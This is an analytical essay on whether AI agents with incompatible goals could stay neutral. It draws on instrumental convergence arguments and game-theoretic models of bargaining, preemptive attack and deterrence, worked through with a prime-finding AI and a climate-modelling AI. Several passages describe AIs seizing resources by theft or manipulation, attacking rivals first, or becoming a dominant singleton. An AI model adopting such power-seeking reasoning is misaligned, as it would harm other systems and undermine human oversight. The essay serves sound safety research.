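# Neutral coexistence between AI systems with incompatible values

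## What neutral coexistence means and why it is in doubt

Neutral coexistence between AI systems is a lasting state in which they neither attack nor help each other, though each could do either. It is unclear whether such a state could hold. The question arises because many developers are building AI agents at once, and agents from different developers will not all have the same goals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect some cooperation and some competition even among agents that serve their users faithfully, much as in human society.

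Two AIs might run in the same data centre on the output of one power plant. The first searches for as many prime numbers as it can find, and the second simulates ancient climates in as much detail as the hardware allows. Neither has any goal concerning the other. Saying that a program "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it picks the actions most likely to bring that thing about. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system in roughly this way, whatever its internal design.

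The first AI's terminal goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is finding primes. It wants electricity only as a means to that goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls terminal goals "final goals" and argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If he is right, the two AIs will not come to share a goal merely by becoming more intelligent.

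Goals are incompatible when the same resources cannot fully meet all of them. Finding primes and simulating past climates do not contradict each other, but both goals are open-ended, so no power plant is large enough to satisfy both. If the first AI wanted only a thousand primes and the second a single coarse simulation, one modest plant might be enough.

Hostility means valuing another agent's loss in itself. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton describes its extreme form, pure spite, in which an agent acts as if to minimise whatever the other agent is trying to maximise. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) Clifton thinks pure spite is unlikely but takes milder versions seriously because training could produce them. If developers keep the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can benefit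 from lowering a rival's score even when its own score falls somewhat. The indifference of the two AIs is therefore an assumption that real systems may not satisfy. It is made here to isolate the problem that remains when neither AI wants to harm the other.

Game theorists call their situation a mixed-motive game, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Each AI would gain from a larger share of the electricity, but both would lose if a struggle over it wrecked the plant. An equilibrium of such a game is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Suppose each AI draws 50 megawatts, and either could seize the other's 50 but would lose the equivalent of 20 through damage to its equipment. Attacking a passive neighbour then yields 80 while restraint yields 50, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. If the damage were equivalent to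 60, attacking would yield only 40, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium even though neither AI's attitude to the other had changed.

An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but when both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An equilibrium also need not last. The restraint in the second case holds only while the damage stays high, and an AI that found a less destructive way to seize electricity would have less reason to hold back.

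### What neutrality leaves out

The words "though each could" in the definition matter because two AIs that cannot reach each other's machines are only separated. Their peace is no evidence of what either would do if it had the opportunity.

Neutral coexistence also involves less cooperation than an alliance or trade. In an alliance, the AIs would help each other, for instance against a third system. In trade, the prime finder might lend idle processors at night in exchange for extra electricity by day. The line between neutrality and trade is blurry, since a single swap hardly makes two agents partners, but regular exchange that both have come to rely on is a different relationship from leaving each other alone. Neutral AIs may promise not to attack each other, without promising to help, or they may have no agreement at all.

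Under two other arrangements, the AIs would no longer be two independent parties. In a goal merger, agents jointly adopt a single goal that weighs all their goals, or build a successor that has such a goal. Clifton describes a version known as a "value handshake", in which the AIs make a treaty credible by building a new system whose goal is to act according to it. Here the new system might be a single AI that looks for primes and simulates climates in agreed proportions. In domination, one AI decides how all the machines run. Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a superintelligent agent that faces no significant rivals or opposition and can therefore set policy for the whole world on its own. A singleton might let the other AI go on simulating climates, but this would be toleration, which the singleton could withdraw.

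### Why indifference does not bring peace

The main reason to doubt neutrality is that AI systems with different goals may still seek the same resources. In his talk *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will share certain "drives", tendencies that a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is to acquire resources. He said that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost every goal, and that a system has no built-in concern for whom it hurts in getting them.

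Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot that wants only to win chess games. It could use money to buy chess books and tutors, and it needs computers to run its algorithms, so it has a reason to rob banks and break into other machines. Where others already hold the resources, Omohundro expects such systems to go after them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The argument alone does not establish whether a given system would choose trade or one of the other methods. He also expects these systems to act quickly, since whoever gets to a resource first can keep others from using it.

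Bostrom named the general pattern instrumental convergence: agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. He also doubts that modest goals are a safeguard. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, with less benefit each time but no reason to stop. The example assumes, as he states, that using the extra resources sacrifices nothing the agent values. That assumption would fail if a neighbour resisted.

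*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the argument mathematically. Its model universe has *n* regions, each in some state, and an agent that can spend resources in any region and sometimes gets resources back. The agent's utility is a sum over regions, U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ, and the agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same whatever state that region is in. A "cheap lunch" in a region is a course of action that may need resources at the start but returns them and yields new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a region to which the agent is indifferent offers a cheap lunch, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan involves taking resources from that region. A similar result holds if the agent cares slightly about the region. If the region's state can change the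 agent's utility by at most Δ, the agent still takes the resources whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than Δ.

In their toy example, each region is a row of *m* cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and gains the agent one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to flip a cell between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible across all regions except one, which it gives no weight. As long as the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the cells in the unweighted region.

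Benson-Tilsen and Soares had humans in mind as the occupants of that region, but the proof does not depend on who lives there, so the climate modeller could take their place. However, the model has only one planner, and they acknowledge that it can handle other agents only by assuming that the planner has some general way to predict the results of its actions. If the occupant guards its machines or strikes back, the planner may lose a lot of its own resources in taking the occupant's, and the theorem does not cover that case. They interpret their result to mean that an agent will trade only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking. Whether two AIs of similar strength would trade therefore depends heavily on how much each would lose by trying to take the other's resources.

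The same consideration bears on the most natural argument for neutrality, that there are enough resources for everyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute a version of it to Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that abundance elsewhere gives an agent no reason to pass up what is nearby. Someone who expects restraint has to show that the agent would lose more than it gained by taking the nearby resources. That seems correct, but it is much harder to show for a defenceless region than for one that contains another capable AI.

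Bostrom himself cautioned that strategic considerations complicate the argument when a superintelligence cannot rule out other powerful agents. He wrote that these complications were not yet fully understood and might significantly qualify his conclusions.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. He points out that an agent may not pursue a useful resource at others' expense, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He adds that wanting some power is very different from wanting all of it. Both points are about AI's threat to humans, but they also apply to conflict between AI systems. By assumption the prime finder doesn't care about the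 climate modeller's welfare, but it could still have a scruple about taking what another agent holds, or be content to take a little electricity. The scruple would restrain it only if it outweighed the gain, which is again the comparison with Δ.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He models agents that maximise expected utility, represents ignorance of their goals by drawing their utilities at random, and treats power as the range of prospects that an agent can bring about. On each of his four definitions, an agent with random utilities is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. However, many pairs of positions have no ranking, and the theory makes no prediction about those. It is most informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney thinks it may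 be relatively uninformative in a world of many powers, where no agent can hope for near-absolute power and trying to seize it is dangerous.

That is encouraging for neutrality, but Tarsney also asks whether one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. It need not. If each of a group of friends would go along with any other's choice of pizza toppings, they all have complete power over the pizza. But he finds it plausible that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer. The prime finder controls its own electricity only if the climate modeller cannot cut it off, so even an AI content with its half has some reason to want the other to be weaker.

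This removes the simplest reason to expect peace between the two AIs, that neither has anything against the other, though it doesn't mean they will go to war.

### What counts as conflict

The research is harder to read because it uses "conflict" in a technical sense. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that lies off the Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Clifton similarly uses "costly conflict" for an outcome when there was another outcome that all the agents would have preferred.

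Suppose each AI gets 50 units of work done alone, and swapping idle machine time would raise both to 60. If they leave each other alone, the outcome is off the frontier because both could do better, so Hammond and colleagues' definition would count it as conflict even though neither disturbs the other. Now suppose the prime finder takes over the whole data centre without breaking anything and gets 120 units done, while the climate modeller gets none. If 120 is the most the machines can yield, nobody can raise the climate modeller's output without lowering the prime finder's. The takeover is therefore on the frontier and doesn't count as conflict under the definition.

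The broad usage of "conflict" makes sense for a study of cooperation failures, and Hammond and colleagues note that others use the word more narrowly. But the broad usage classifies cases backwards when the subject is neutrality, so from here on "conflict" means attack, seizure or sabotage. Identifying seizure requires a baseline, because two AIs that draw on a common pool may disagree about whose electricity is whose. In the running example, the baseline is the electricity each AI already draws.

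However, the broad definition captures an important problem with strict neutrality. Whenever a useful trade is available, systems that stay strictly neutral miss out on its gains, which gives them a reason to abandon neutrality.

### How neutrality can end, and what evidence there is

Neutrality can therefore end in two ways. One side may come to expect more from taking than from restraint and start a fight, or neutrality may give way without a fight to trade, a merger of goals, or rule by one agent. Showing that AIs would avoid war is thus not enough to show that they would stay neutral. Some of the strongest reasons to expect peace are reasons to expect deals. For example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss writers who hold that trade and cooperation are convergent goals, useful to almost any agent. If those writers are right, the two AIs may be safe from each other and still not remain neutral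 for long.

The evidence on neutral coexistence between AI systems is indirect. Formal theories of bargaining and deterrence can show which arrangements are stable under stated assumptions, and arguments about advanced AI concern which of those assumptions would hold. Rival states have sometimes left each other alone for long periods, but states, unlike AI systems, are made up of people. Other evidence comes from experiments with trained agents and language models, and from automated systems that already operate in shared environments.

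Much of the theory still concerns one AI and humanity. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that a capable enough AGI with a long enough time horizon would confront humans unless strong alignment or institutions prevented it, but it does not cover interactions among several AGIs. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that there were not yet many mixed-motive interactions involving AI systems. AI agents have become more common since, but no one has yet observed highly advanced AIs with known, incompatible terminal goals coexisting. A large part of the difficulty is knowing what an AI's goals are. An experimenter can specify a simple agent's reward exactly, and the agent may still learn a different goal. In one of Thorstad's examples of misgeneralisation, an agent rewarded for opening chests learns to collect keys. It is harder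 still to say what, if anything, a large language model wants for its own sake.

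## When two rivals prefer a settlement to a fight

If the two AIs fought over their data centre, they would damage part of it. Whoever won, both would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand and keep the machines intact. War between states also harms both sides, and in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) developed a theory of what stops them from finding a settlement they both prefer. He treated each state as a single rational agent, so his theory applies to AI systems more easily than theories about national pride or the ambitions of generals.

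### The bargaining range

The prime finder, A, and the climate modeller, B, are dividing a prize worth 1, here the whole output of the power plant. A's share is *x*. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Either way, A loses *a* and B loses *b* by fighting, in the same units as the prize. On average, then, a fight is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

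A prefers a settlement to a fight if *x* > *p* − *a*. B receives 1 − *x*, so it prefers the settlement if 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as *x* < *p* + *b*. Every division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both than fighting. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the combined losses from a fight, so a range exists whenever fighting causes some loss.

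Suppose A and B both want something worth 1. If they fight, A wins it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 whatever the outcome. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, or 0.8 in total, while a settlement divides the full 1. Both do better by settling if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7.

The derivation doesn't require shared values, but it does require both sides to regard the damage from fighting as a loss. A hostile AI would count part of its rival's losses, *b*, as a gain, which would shrink the range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon also points out that *a* and *b* measure costs relative to what a side could win. An AI with modest goals, which has little use for more electricity, therefore has high costs in this sense even if a fight would barely damage its machines.

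The range shows that some peaceful division exists, but not that the present one is safe. In the running example, each AI draws half the electricity, which is the bottom of the range, where A is indifferent between keeping its share and fighting. If A's chance of winning were 0.7, the range would run from 0.6 to 0.8. A would then rather fight than keep half, and B could preserve the peace only by giving up a tenth of the electricity. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a fully informed B would always make this concession. A accepts a share equal to what it expects from fighting, so B keeps everything the two save by not fighting.

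In Fearon's own version of the bargaining, A takes a new share, and B either accepts it or goes to war. If neither side has private information, A takes exactly as much as B will tolerate. Starting from an even split with *p* = 0.6, A would take another fifth of the plant, bringing its share to 0.7. Political scientists count this as peace because nobody fights, but A has still seized part of B's share. Two AIs that behaved this way would not be leaving each other alone.

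### Hidden strength and bluffing

Rational parties may fail to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting because each knows things about itself that the other does not. Suppose *p* is still 0.6 and A's cost is still 0.1, but A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25. B would let A have up to 0.65 if its cost is low and up to 0.85 if its cost is high. If A demands 0.65, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.85, B accepts half the time and fights the other half. A fight is worth 0.5 to A, so this demand gets A 0.675 on average. A therefore does better by demanding 0.85, even though that brings an even chance of a war that full information would have prevented.

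A can't find out how much B would lose by fighting just by asking. B gets a better deal if A believes that B would lose little, so B would say so whether or not it was true. Fearon proves that in his model mere statements like this leave the risk of war unchanged. To be believed, B has to do something that would be too expensive or dangerous for a weaker party, as states do when they mobilise troops or sign alliances. These signals don't remove the risk of war, and they can add to it, because taking an action that makes war more likely is a good way to show that one isn't afraid of it. Fearon allows that repeated dealings can help if they give a party a reputation to protect.

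Private information can also leave both sides too confident. In one of his examples, two parties can divide $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. With even chances, a fight is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If each is sure it would win, each insists on at least $80, and no split satisfies both. Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so on his account they can disagree only if one knows something the other does not. He illustrates this with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew its own army better. It could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe its claims of strength, and explaining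 how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

Two AIs that could inspect each other thoroughly would not have this problem, but they could still go to war. Powell argues that private information is a poor explanation for long wars, since after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. He adds that learning more about a rival can even bring war closer. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and fought once it was confident that satisfying him would take more than it was willing to give. To explain cases like this, he looks for causes of war that would operate even if neither side had secrets.

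### Prizes that do not divide

Some prizes cannot be split. Suppose the plant had a single control system, which only one AI could run, or that A's search for primes needed at least 80 per cent of the electricity to work. A 60 per cent share would then be useless to A, but a 60 per cent chance of everything would still be worth having. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a rational war, but he doubted that this often happens, because the parties can usually compensate each other in some other way, take turns, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have avoided damaging wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

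Powell turned the lottery into a general argument. War over an indivisible prize is itself a lottery, but one in which both sides lose something by fighting. With the numbers above, a fight gives A a 60 per cent chance of the plant and a certain loss of 0.1, so it is worth 0.5 to A. A draw with the same odds avoids that loss. It is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, against 0.5 and 0.3 for fighting, so both should prefer it. But if A loses the draw, it holds nothing, and a fight is still worth 0.5, so A gains by ignoring the result. Powell concludes that an indivisible prize causes war only when the parties cannot bind themselves to a deal, which makes it a commitment problem: both want the deal, but it fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. He says the same of parties that like to gamble.

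The argument seems right but limited, and AI systems may seldom compete over something indivisible anyway, since electricity, processors and machine time come in small units. Whether the parties can be held to their agreement matters much more.

### The advantage of striking first

One reason to break a deal is that a surprise attack gives the attacker an advantage. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is betrayed may not survive to retaliate.

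Let *p*_f be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and *p*_s its chance if B does. A will hold back only if its share is more than *p*_f − *a*, and B only if A's share is less than *p*_s + *b*. A division that satisfies both exists only if the advantage of attacking first, *p*_f − *p*_s, is smaller than the total loss from fighting, *a* + *b*. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and A wins 65 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 55 per cent if B does. Any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65 is then stable. If the figures are 75 and 45 per cent, A will hold back only if it gets more than 0.65, and B only if A gets less than 0.55, so under any division at least one of them does better by attacking.

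Fearon doubted that states often face an advantage from attacking first so large that no settlement is better for both than war. European leaders in July 1914 exaggerated that advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more likely that the advantage of surprise narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. He was writing about armies and railways, and his formula is no reason to expect the same figures for attacks on computer systems.

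### When one side is getting stronger

A change in relative strength creates a similar temptation over a longer time. Suppose the plant now yields 1 unit every period forever, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. A unit one period from now is then worth 0.9 today, a unit two periods from now is worth 0.81, and so on, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Fighting takes 1 unit from A in total, and the winner keeps the plant for good. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today, but B is about to install new processors that will lower it to 0.3 from the next period on.

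If A attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. To avoid a fight, B can hand over everything the plant yields in the first period, which is worth 1. But once the processors are running, B sets the terms and will leave A only what A could then get by fighting, 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The best peace B can credibly offer is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to A. This is less than 5, so A attacks.

Fighting now leaves both sides worse off than a permanent split that gave A 55 per cent of the output. The split would be worth 5.5 to A and 4.5 to B, while fighting now is worth 5 to A and, if B's costs are also 1, only 3 to B. But after the shift a fight would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to B, so B would demand better terms, and A can foresee this. As Fearon emphasises, the declining side attacks because it expects a peace in which it will have to accept much less, not because it expects to be attacked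 later. This can happen even if neither side is greedy by nature or mistaken about the other.

A smaller shift does no harm. If A's chance falls only to 0.55, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5.5 − 1) = 5.05, which is just more than 5, and A holds back. In general, if A's chance of winning falls once from *p*₁ to *p*₂ and a fight costs it *c* in all, A attacks when

*p*₁ − δ*p*₂ > (1 − δ) + *c*(1 − δ)².

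With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.11. The left-hand side is 0.33 when A's chance falls to 0.3, and 0.105 when it falls to 0.55. The two sides are equal when A's chance falls to about 0.544, so a loss of less than six percentage points in a single period is enough to start a war.

That threshold is low partly because the stronger B dictates terms and keeps everything saved by not fighting. Powell derived a condition that also covers more generous arrangements. B can never credibly promise to accept less than it could get by fighting, but it might promise A the rest. In the example, B could secure 6 after the shift, which leaves 4 for A. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to A, so A still attacks. The table compares three sizes of shift when each side loses 1 by fighting.

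| A's chance of winning after the shift | Value to A of fighting now | Value of peace if B later dictates terms | Value of peace if B promises A as much as it credibly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 | 5.05 | 6.85 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4.60 | 6.40 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.80 | 4.60 |

When A's chance of winning falls to 0.5, whether the two sides fight depends on who will set the terms afterwards. When it falls to 0.3, no arrangement that B would keep can prevent a fight. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. The shift is the growth in what the rising side could secure by force, which is 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 when A's chance falls to 0.3. This exceeds the surplus, which is what the two sides together would save by not fighting now, 10 − (5 + 3) = 2.

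The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning a fight falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over six periods, by 0.05 each time, B can keep the peace throughout, even if it dictates terms. It gives A 95 per cent of the first period's output, 90 per cent of the second's, and so on as A weakens. At every step, this settlement is worth exactly as much to A as a fight.

Patience makes a settlement harder to reach, contrary to the common view that agents who care about the future cooperate more readily. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the whole stream of output is worth only 2, and attacking now would bring A 0.2. A would do far better to take the first period's output, worth 1, and give up the rest. An AI that expected to run for a very long time would have more to lose from a bad settlement.

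Rivals have less reason to fight when fighting is destructive. Powell also considers a fight that permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. When the declining side gets the better of the bargaining, very patient rivals fight if the shift in the odds is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is about 11 percentage points if the fight destroys a tenth of the plant's output, and 100 points if it destroys half, in which case even a complete reversal of strength need not cause a war.

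A rival may also choose to fight because keeping its strength constant takes too much of its output. Suppose A receives 60 per cent of the output in every period, so that peace is worth 6 to it and a fight only 5. If it must spend 0.15 per period on guarding its machines, peace is worth only 4.5, and A would rather fight once, provided that victory would end the need for guards. Powell's example is President Eisenhower, who wrote in 1953 that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to a form of dictatorship. Neutrality between two AIs has the same problem if it depends on heavy defences, because they must spend output on those defences in every period.

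### Bargaining over power itself

In these examples, B cannot limit the shift in power and can offer A only a share of the output. Thomas Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side would not offer part of its future strength instead. B could give A some of its new processors now, or install fewer, rather than promise to behave well once they are running. If that keeps A's chance of winning at 0.55, A has no reason to attack, even if it does not trust B's intentions.

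Chadefaux proves this for a two-period model in which the parties divide both a territory and a separate stock of military resources. Each side's share of the resources determines its chance of winning. When the parties can bargain over both, every equilibrium is peaceful, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers limited their fleets, as an example. The United States had been building a navy that would have overtaken Britain's, and the deal involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. He suspects that such bargains are more common than they appear, because a state that expects trouble may quietly choose not to build the ships. That is plausible but hard to test, since a decision not to build leaves little evidence.

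The proof assumes that the parties can transfer strength in any amount, and that strength has no use except in war. Chadefaux examines what happens when these assumptions fail. A side cannot hand back knowledge or experience, though he thinks it can often make up for them by giving away more equipment. An AI that had found a better method of attack might likewise offset it by surrendering processors. Some capabilities also cannot be divided, such as a state's first nuclear weapon. The rising side may then have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it puts itself in danger.

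The assumption that strength is useless in peacetime is the most doubtful one for AI systems. Electricity and processors are useful for winning fights and also for finding primes. When the prize is itself a source of power, each concession weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, this doesn't lead to war if the odds change smoothly with the division of the prize. The stronger side makes a series of small demands, and the weaker side accepts each of them. War becomes possible when a small transfer, such as control of a mountain pass or of the switch that cuts off a rival's electricity, changes the odds abruptly. Fearon's model also assumes that both sides discount the future at the same rate. Chadefaux found that if the declining side is patient and the rising side is not, they may fight even though the odds change smoothly.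 The declining side then needs a large concession now to protect its future, and the rising side cares too much about the present to make one.

Third parties make the bargain harder still. If B disarms to reassure A, it also weakens itself against a third AI, C, and may lose more to C than it would in a war with A. Chadefaux's model of this is deliberately simple and leaves out alliances, but the problem should grow with the number of rivals. He adds that domestic politics can block such deals, and that a new leader may abandon a schedule of disarmament. An AI has no voters, but its developer could have the same effect as a new leader by retraining or replacing it.

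Even where this remedy works, it moves the parties away from neutrality. An AI that gives a rival processors to keep it strong enough not to panic is helping that rival. Strictly neutral AIs would make no such transfers, so they would have to rely on shifts in power being small or slow.

### Laboratory tests of the theory

The theory describes perfectly rational parties. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Kai Quek (2015) tested it on people, who played the leaders of two countries bargaining over 10 points. Each player lost a fixed number of points in a war, 2 in the version where this number was public. Before that deduction, a war gave each country 5 points in the first stage, when they were equally strong, and gave Country A 7 and Country B 3 in the second, when A was stronger. In the first stage, A proposed a division, and B could either accept it and go on to the second stage or fight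 at once.

Quek varied whether A could change its proposal after becoming stronger. With enforcement, the computer held A to its first proposal. Without enforcement, A could demand more, and B could then accept or fight from a weaker position. Quek also varied whether the players knew each other's costs of war. In the private version, each player knew only that the other's cost was 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, each equally likely.

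The supplement to Quek's article works out what rational players would do. With public costs and enforcement, a first-stage war is worth 5 − 2 = 3 points to B, so A can safely demand 7, and there is no war. Without enforcement, a second-stage war would be worth only 1 point to B. B foresees that A would then raise its demand to 9, so it fights in the first stage for its 3 points. With private costs and enforcement, A faces the same gamble as in the electricity example. If A's own cost is 2, it does best to demand either 6 points, with a 20 per cent risk of war, or 7 points, with a 40 per cent risk.

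Each session had 17 rounds in five scenarios. Five of the first ten rounds had enforcement and five did not. Players met a new, randomly chosen opponent in every round and never met the same one twice in a scenario, so they could not build reputations or take revenge. At the end, the computer picked nine rounds and paid players 50 cents for each point earned in them, so nobody could earn more than $45 from the game.

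Quek found that the commitment problem made conflict much more common. Private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift. This second result partly fits the theory, which predicts war without enforcement whether the costs are public or private. With enforcement, though, private costs should have caused some wars and public costs none. The experiment therefore supports the argument about commitment more strongly than the argument about bluffing.

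The design also made peace harder to reach. A's first proposal took effect only if both sides reached agreement in the second stage, so A could not pay B in advance. In Fearon's model the rising side can hand over the first period's yield, and in Chadefaux's it can hand over strength. Quek's players had neither option. Quek acknowledges in the supplement that the players were not a representative sample of national leaders and that the stakes were small, but suggests that the small stakes may lead the experiment to understate the effect, if people trust each other less when lives are at risk.

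Other experiments support two more parts of the theory. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Dustin Tingley (2011) paid people to bargain while their relative strength changed, and found that more of them broke off bargaining at a cost to themselves when the future counted for more. This matches the effect of patience in the worked example. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) let the rising side make an offer in the first stage. When fighting was expensive and the offer was large enough, wars of this kind almost disappeared.

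## When each side leaves the other alone without an agreement

Two AIs can be at peace without having agreed on anything. If the prime finder would lose more by breaking into the climate modeller's machines than it would gain, it will leave them alone, and the climate modeller does not need a promise from it. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making it a net loss for the attacker. Mutual deterrence comes closer to strict neutrality than a bargain does, because the two sides need not compensate each other or even communicate. But they do have to spend resources on defence, and that burden can itself become a reason to fight.

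### The price of secure property

Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, modelled agents that divide their resources among production, offensive weapons and fortifications, which protect property without helping anyone seize it. Grossman and Kim focused on what they called a nonaggressive equilibrium, in which nobody puts resources into offensive weapons and all claims to property are fully secure.

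A simplified calculation shows when such an equilibrium can exist. Suppose B, the climate modeller, has 100 units of computing capacity. It first sets aside *h* units for defence and runs simulations on the rest. A, the prime finder, sees this and can divert *g* units of its own capacity to an attack, which captures a share θ*g*/(θ*g* + *h*) of B's working capacity. Here θ measures how effective a unit of attack is against a unit of defence. A's first unit of attack brings in about θ(100 − *h*)/*h*, and each further unit brings in less. A therefore leaves B alone if even the first unit does not repay its cost, which requires

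*h* ≥ 100θ/(1 + θ).

If θ is 1/9, B needs 10 units of defence. If θ is 1/4, it needs 20, and if θ is 1, it needs 50. If θ is above 1, B does better to accept some theft. When θ is 4, for example, complete security would take 80 units and leave B only 20. If B puts 50 into defence instead, A takes half of the other 50 and B has 25. B is better off with less secure property in this case, which illustrates why Grossman and Kim call the relation between security and welfare complex. In this version, an equilibrium without attack exists only if attack is no more effective than defence, unit for unit.

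Keeping the peace uses up resources even when nobody attacks. With θ at 1/4, B gives up a fifth of its simulations to guard against an attack, and A must do the same if B could attack it. In a later analysis of territorial disputes, Grossman asked why states that settle a dispute peacefully rarely leave the new border unfortified. Fortifications help make each side's promise not to attack credible, but they wear out or become obsolete. This problem would be severe for two AIs if new methods of breaking into computers kept appearing.

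### When guarding the peace costs more than ending it

The calculation above describes a single decision, but coexisting rivals must choose repeatedly. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and then decide whether to attack. He found conditions under which neither ever attacks. The states can sustain the peaceful outcome that is best for both by considering only their present situation, without a record of each other's past conduct or a promise to enforce, so the result fits a peace without an agreement. Powell also concluded that little about the problem is specific to international politics, which is some reason to apply the model to other parties that have no authority above them.

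Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, identified a weakness in such a peace. In his model, arms deter attacks and also give a state more influence over disputed issues. Both sides would like to spend less on arms, but if they cut back too far, one of them will find it worthwhile to attack. Spending heavily on deterrence also leaves a state with less to enjoy, so it values the status quo less and is more tempted to overturn it. Its rival must then arm more to deter it, which makes the status quo less valuable to the rival as well.

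Numbers make this loop easier to follow. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extended Fearon's model, beginning with a simple version in which two identical sides each receive 1 unit of resources per period and spend *a* of it on arms. They also dispute something worth μ per period, which they share equally in peace. With a discount factor of δ, peace is worth (1 − *a* + μ/2)/(1 − δ) to each side. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* is worth

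1 − *a* + *p*[μ − *c* + δ(1 + λ)]/(1 − δ),

where λ is what the loser's resources are worth to the winner per period and *c* is the cost of the war, spread over all periods. The loser gets nothing after the war, and the winner no longer needs arms.

Suppose each AI's own machines yield 1, a disputed bank of processors yields 0.4, captured machines would yield 0.3, war reduces the yield by 0.3 per period, and δ is 0.9. Peace is then worth 12 − 10*a* and an attack 1 − *a* + 12.7*p*, where *a* is the share of resources an AI devotes to arms and *p* is its chance of winning if it attacks. An AI that devotes 10 per cent of its resources to arms and has a 60 per cent chance of winning values peace at 11 and an attack at about 8.5. If it had to devote 40 per cent, with the same chance of winning, it would prefer to attack, because peace would be worth only 8 and an attack about 8.2. It prefers to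 attack once the share exceeds about 38 per cent, or about 9 per cent if its chance of winning is 80 per cent. An advantage for the attacker therefore lowers the level of arms at which an AI still prefers peace, while it is likely to raise the level needed for deterrence.

This danger worried Eisenhower, and *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe, 2012) turned it into a general explanation of war. If peace destroys more value than a war would, no division of what remains can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting. With the numbers above and even odds, that happens once each side spends more than about 52 per cent on arms. At 55 per cent, peace is worth 6.5 to each AI and war an expected 6.8, so both expect to gain by fighting. Coe concludes that outsiders who prevent such a war by increasing the losses from fighting may leave both sides worse off, unless they also reduce the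 losses under peace.

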